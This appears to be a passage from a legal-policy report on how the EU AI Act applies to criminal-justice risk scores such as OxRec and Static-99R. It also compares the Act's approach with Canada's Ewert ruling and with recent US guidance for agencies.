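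Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. A probation service might satisfy this by telling a man that it gave his high score some weight alongside his record, without explaining why the score was high.

OxRec predicts crime from a person's profile, but the inspectorate concluded that the ban does not cover it because a probation officer makes the final estimate. OxRec's legality therefore depends on officers exercising real judgement. In interviews, some officers said that the score counted as much as their own estimate and meant they had to think less. A university study that the inspectorate cites found that OxRec influenced officers' final estimates of violent reoffending more than any other factor did.

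The ban has applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for risk scores and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Public authorities have longer to comply for tools they already use. Before the amendment, the inspectorate gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for OxRec to meet most of the duties.

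### Why OxRec counts as AI and Static-99R does not

These duties apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, works with some autonomy, and may adapt after people start using it. The probation service argued that OxRec was not AI because it did not keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the word "may" makes adaptation optional. It classed OxRec as AI because a computer had estimated its weights from records with known outcomes, which is a form of machine learning.

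Static-99R is one of the service's three points-based scores for sexual offences, and the inspectorate did not class it as AI. Its developers looked for the facts most closely associated with sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. The inspectorate reasoned that the tool did not infer anything because people had devised its rules.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) are not convinced by the distinction in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"). They think the exception for rules written by people was probably meant for much simpler software, such as a database that lists everyone who bought a certain product last month. If so, Static-99R might count as AI under the Act too.

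One argument against counting OxRec as AI under the EU's AI Act is that people chose its inputs and how to combine them, and the computer only estimated the weights. But that reasoning would also exclude naive Bayes, a simple method that many spam filters use and that computer scientists call machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad definition, but they are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) will eventually have to decide. A narrow definition could keep everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals outside the Act, but it could also leave out scores that affect people's liberty.

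If courts accept the inspectorate's distinction, an agency could avoid the high-risk duties by replacing a fitted regression with points that experts chose. This would favour some simple scores because of how their points were chosen, not because they are readable. RiskSLIM's five-line score for people leaving prison is easier to read than OxRec, but it would probably count as AI because a computer chose the points from past outcomes. An unweighted sum that experts designed would not count as AI even if it predicted worse, so the Act would encourage agencies to use cruder scores.

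Bijlsma and colleagues also point out that staff can complete some tools on paper, and a paper form is not machine-based. So the same table of points could be an AI system on a computer but not on paper. The same duties apply to a regression that counts as AI as to a random forest, though an agency would find the regression easier to explain.

### Canada and guidance for American agencies

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada focused instead on whether risk tools worked for the people being scored. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used. The court held that the service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information, because it had not checked whether the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. One of the five was Static-99, the forerunner of Static-99R. Anyone can add up its points,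 but that could not make up for the missing evidence of validity. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) recommends reforms, which will bind agencies only if legislators or courts adopt them.

In the United States, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organisation, published a framework in March 2026 to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI. In September it published *Critical Case Studies* (2026), three hypothetical examples that include a tool for classifying prisoners. The task force says it does not mean to endorse or reject any category of technology in the abstract, because the same technology can raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects and how much oversight an agency can provide.
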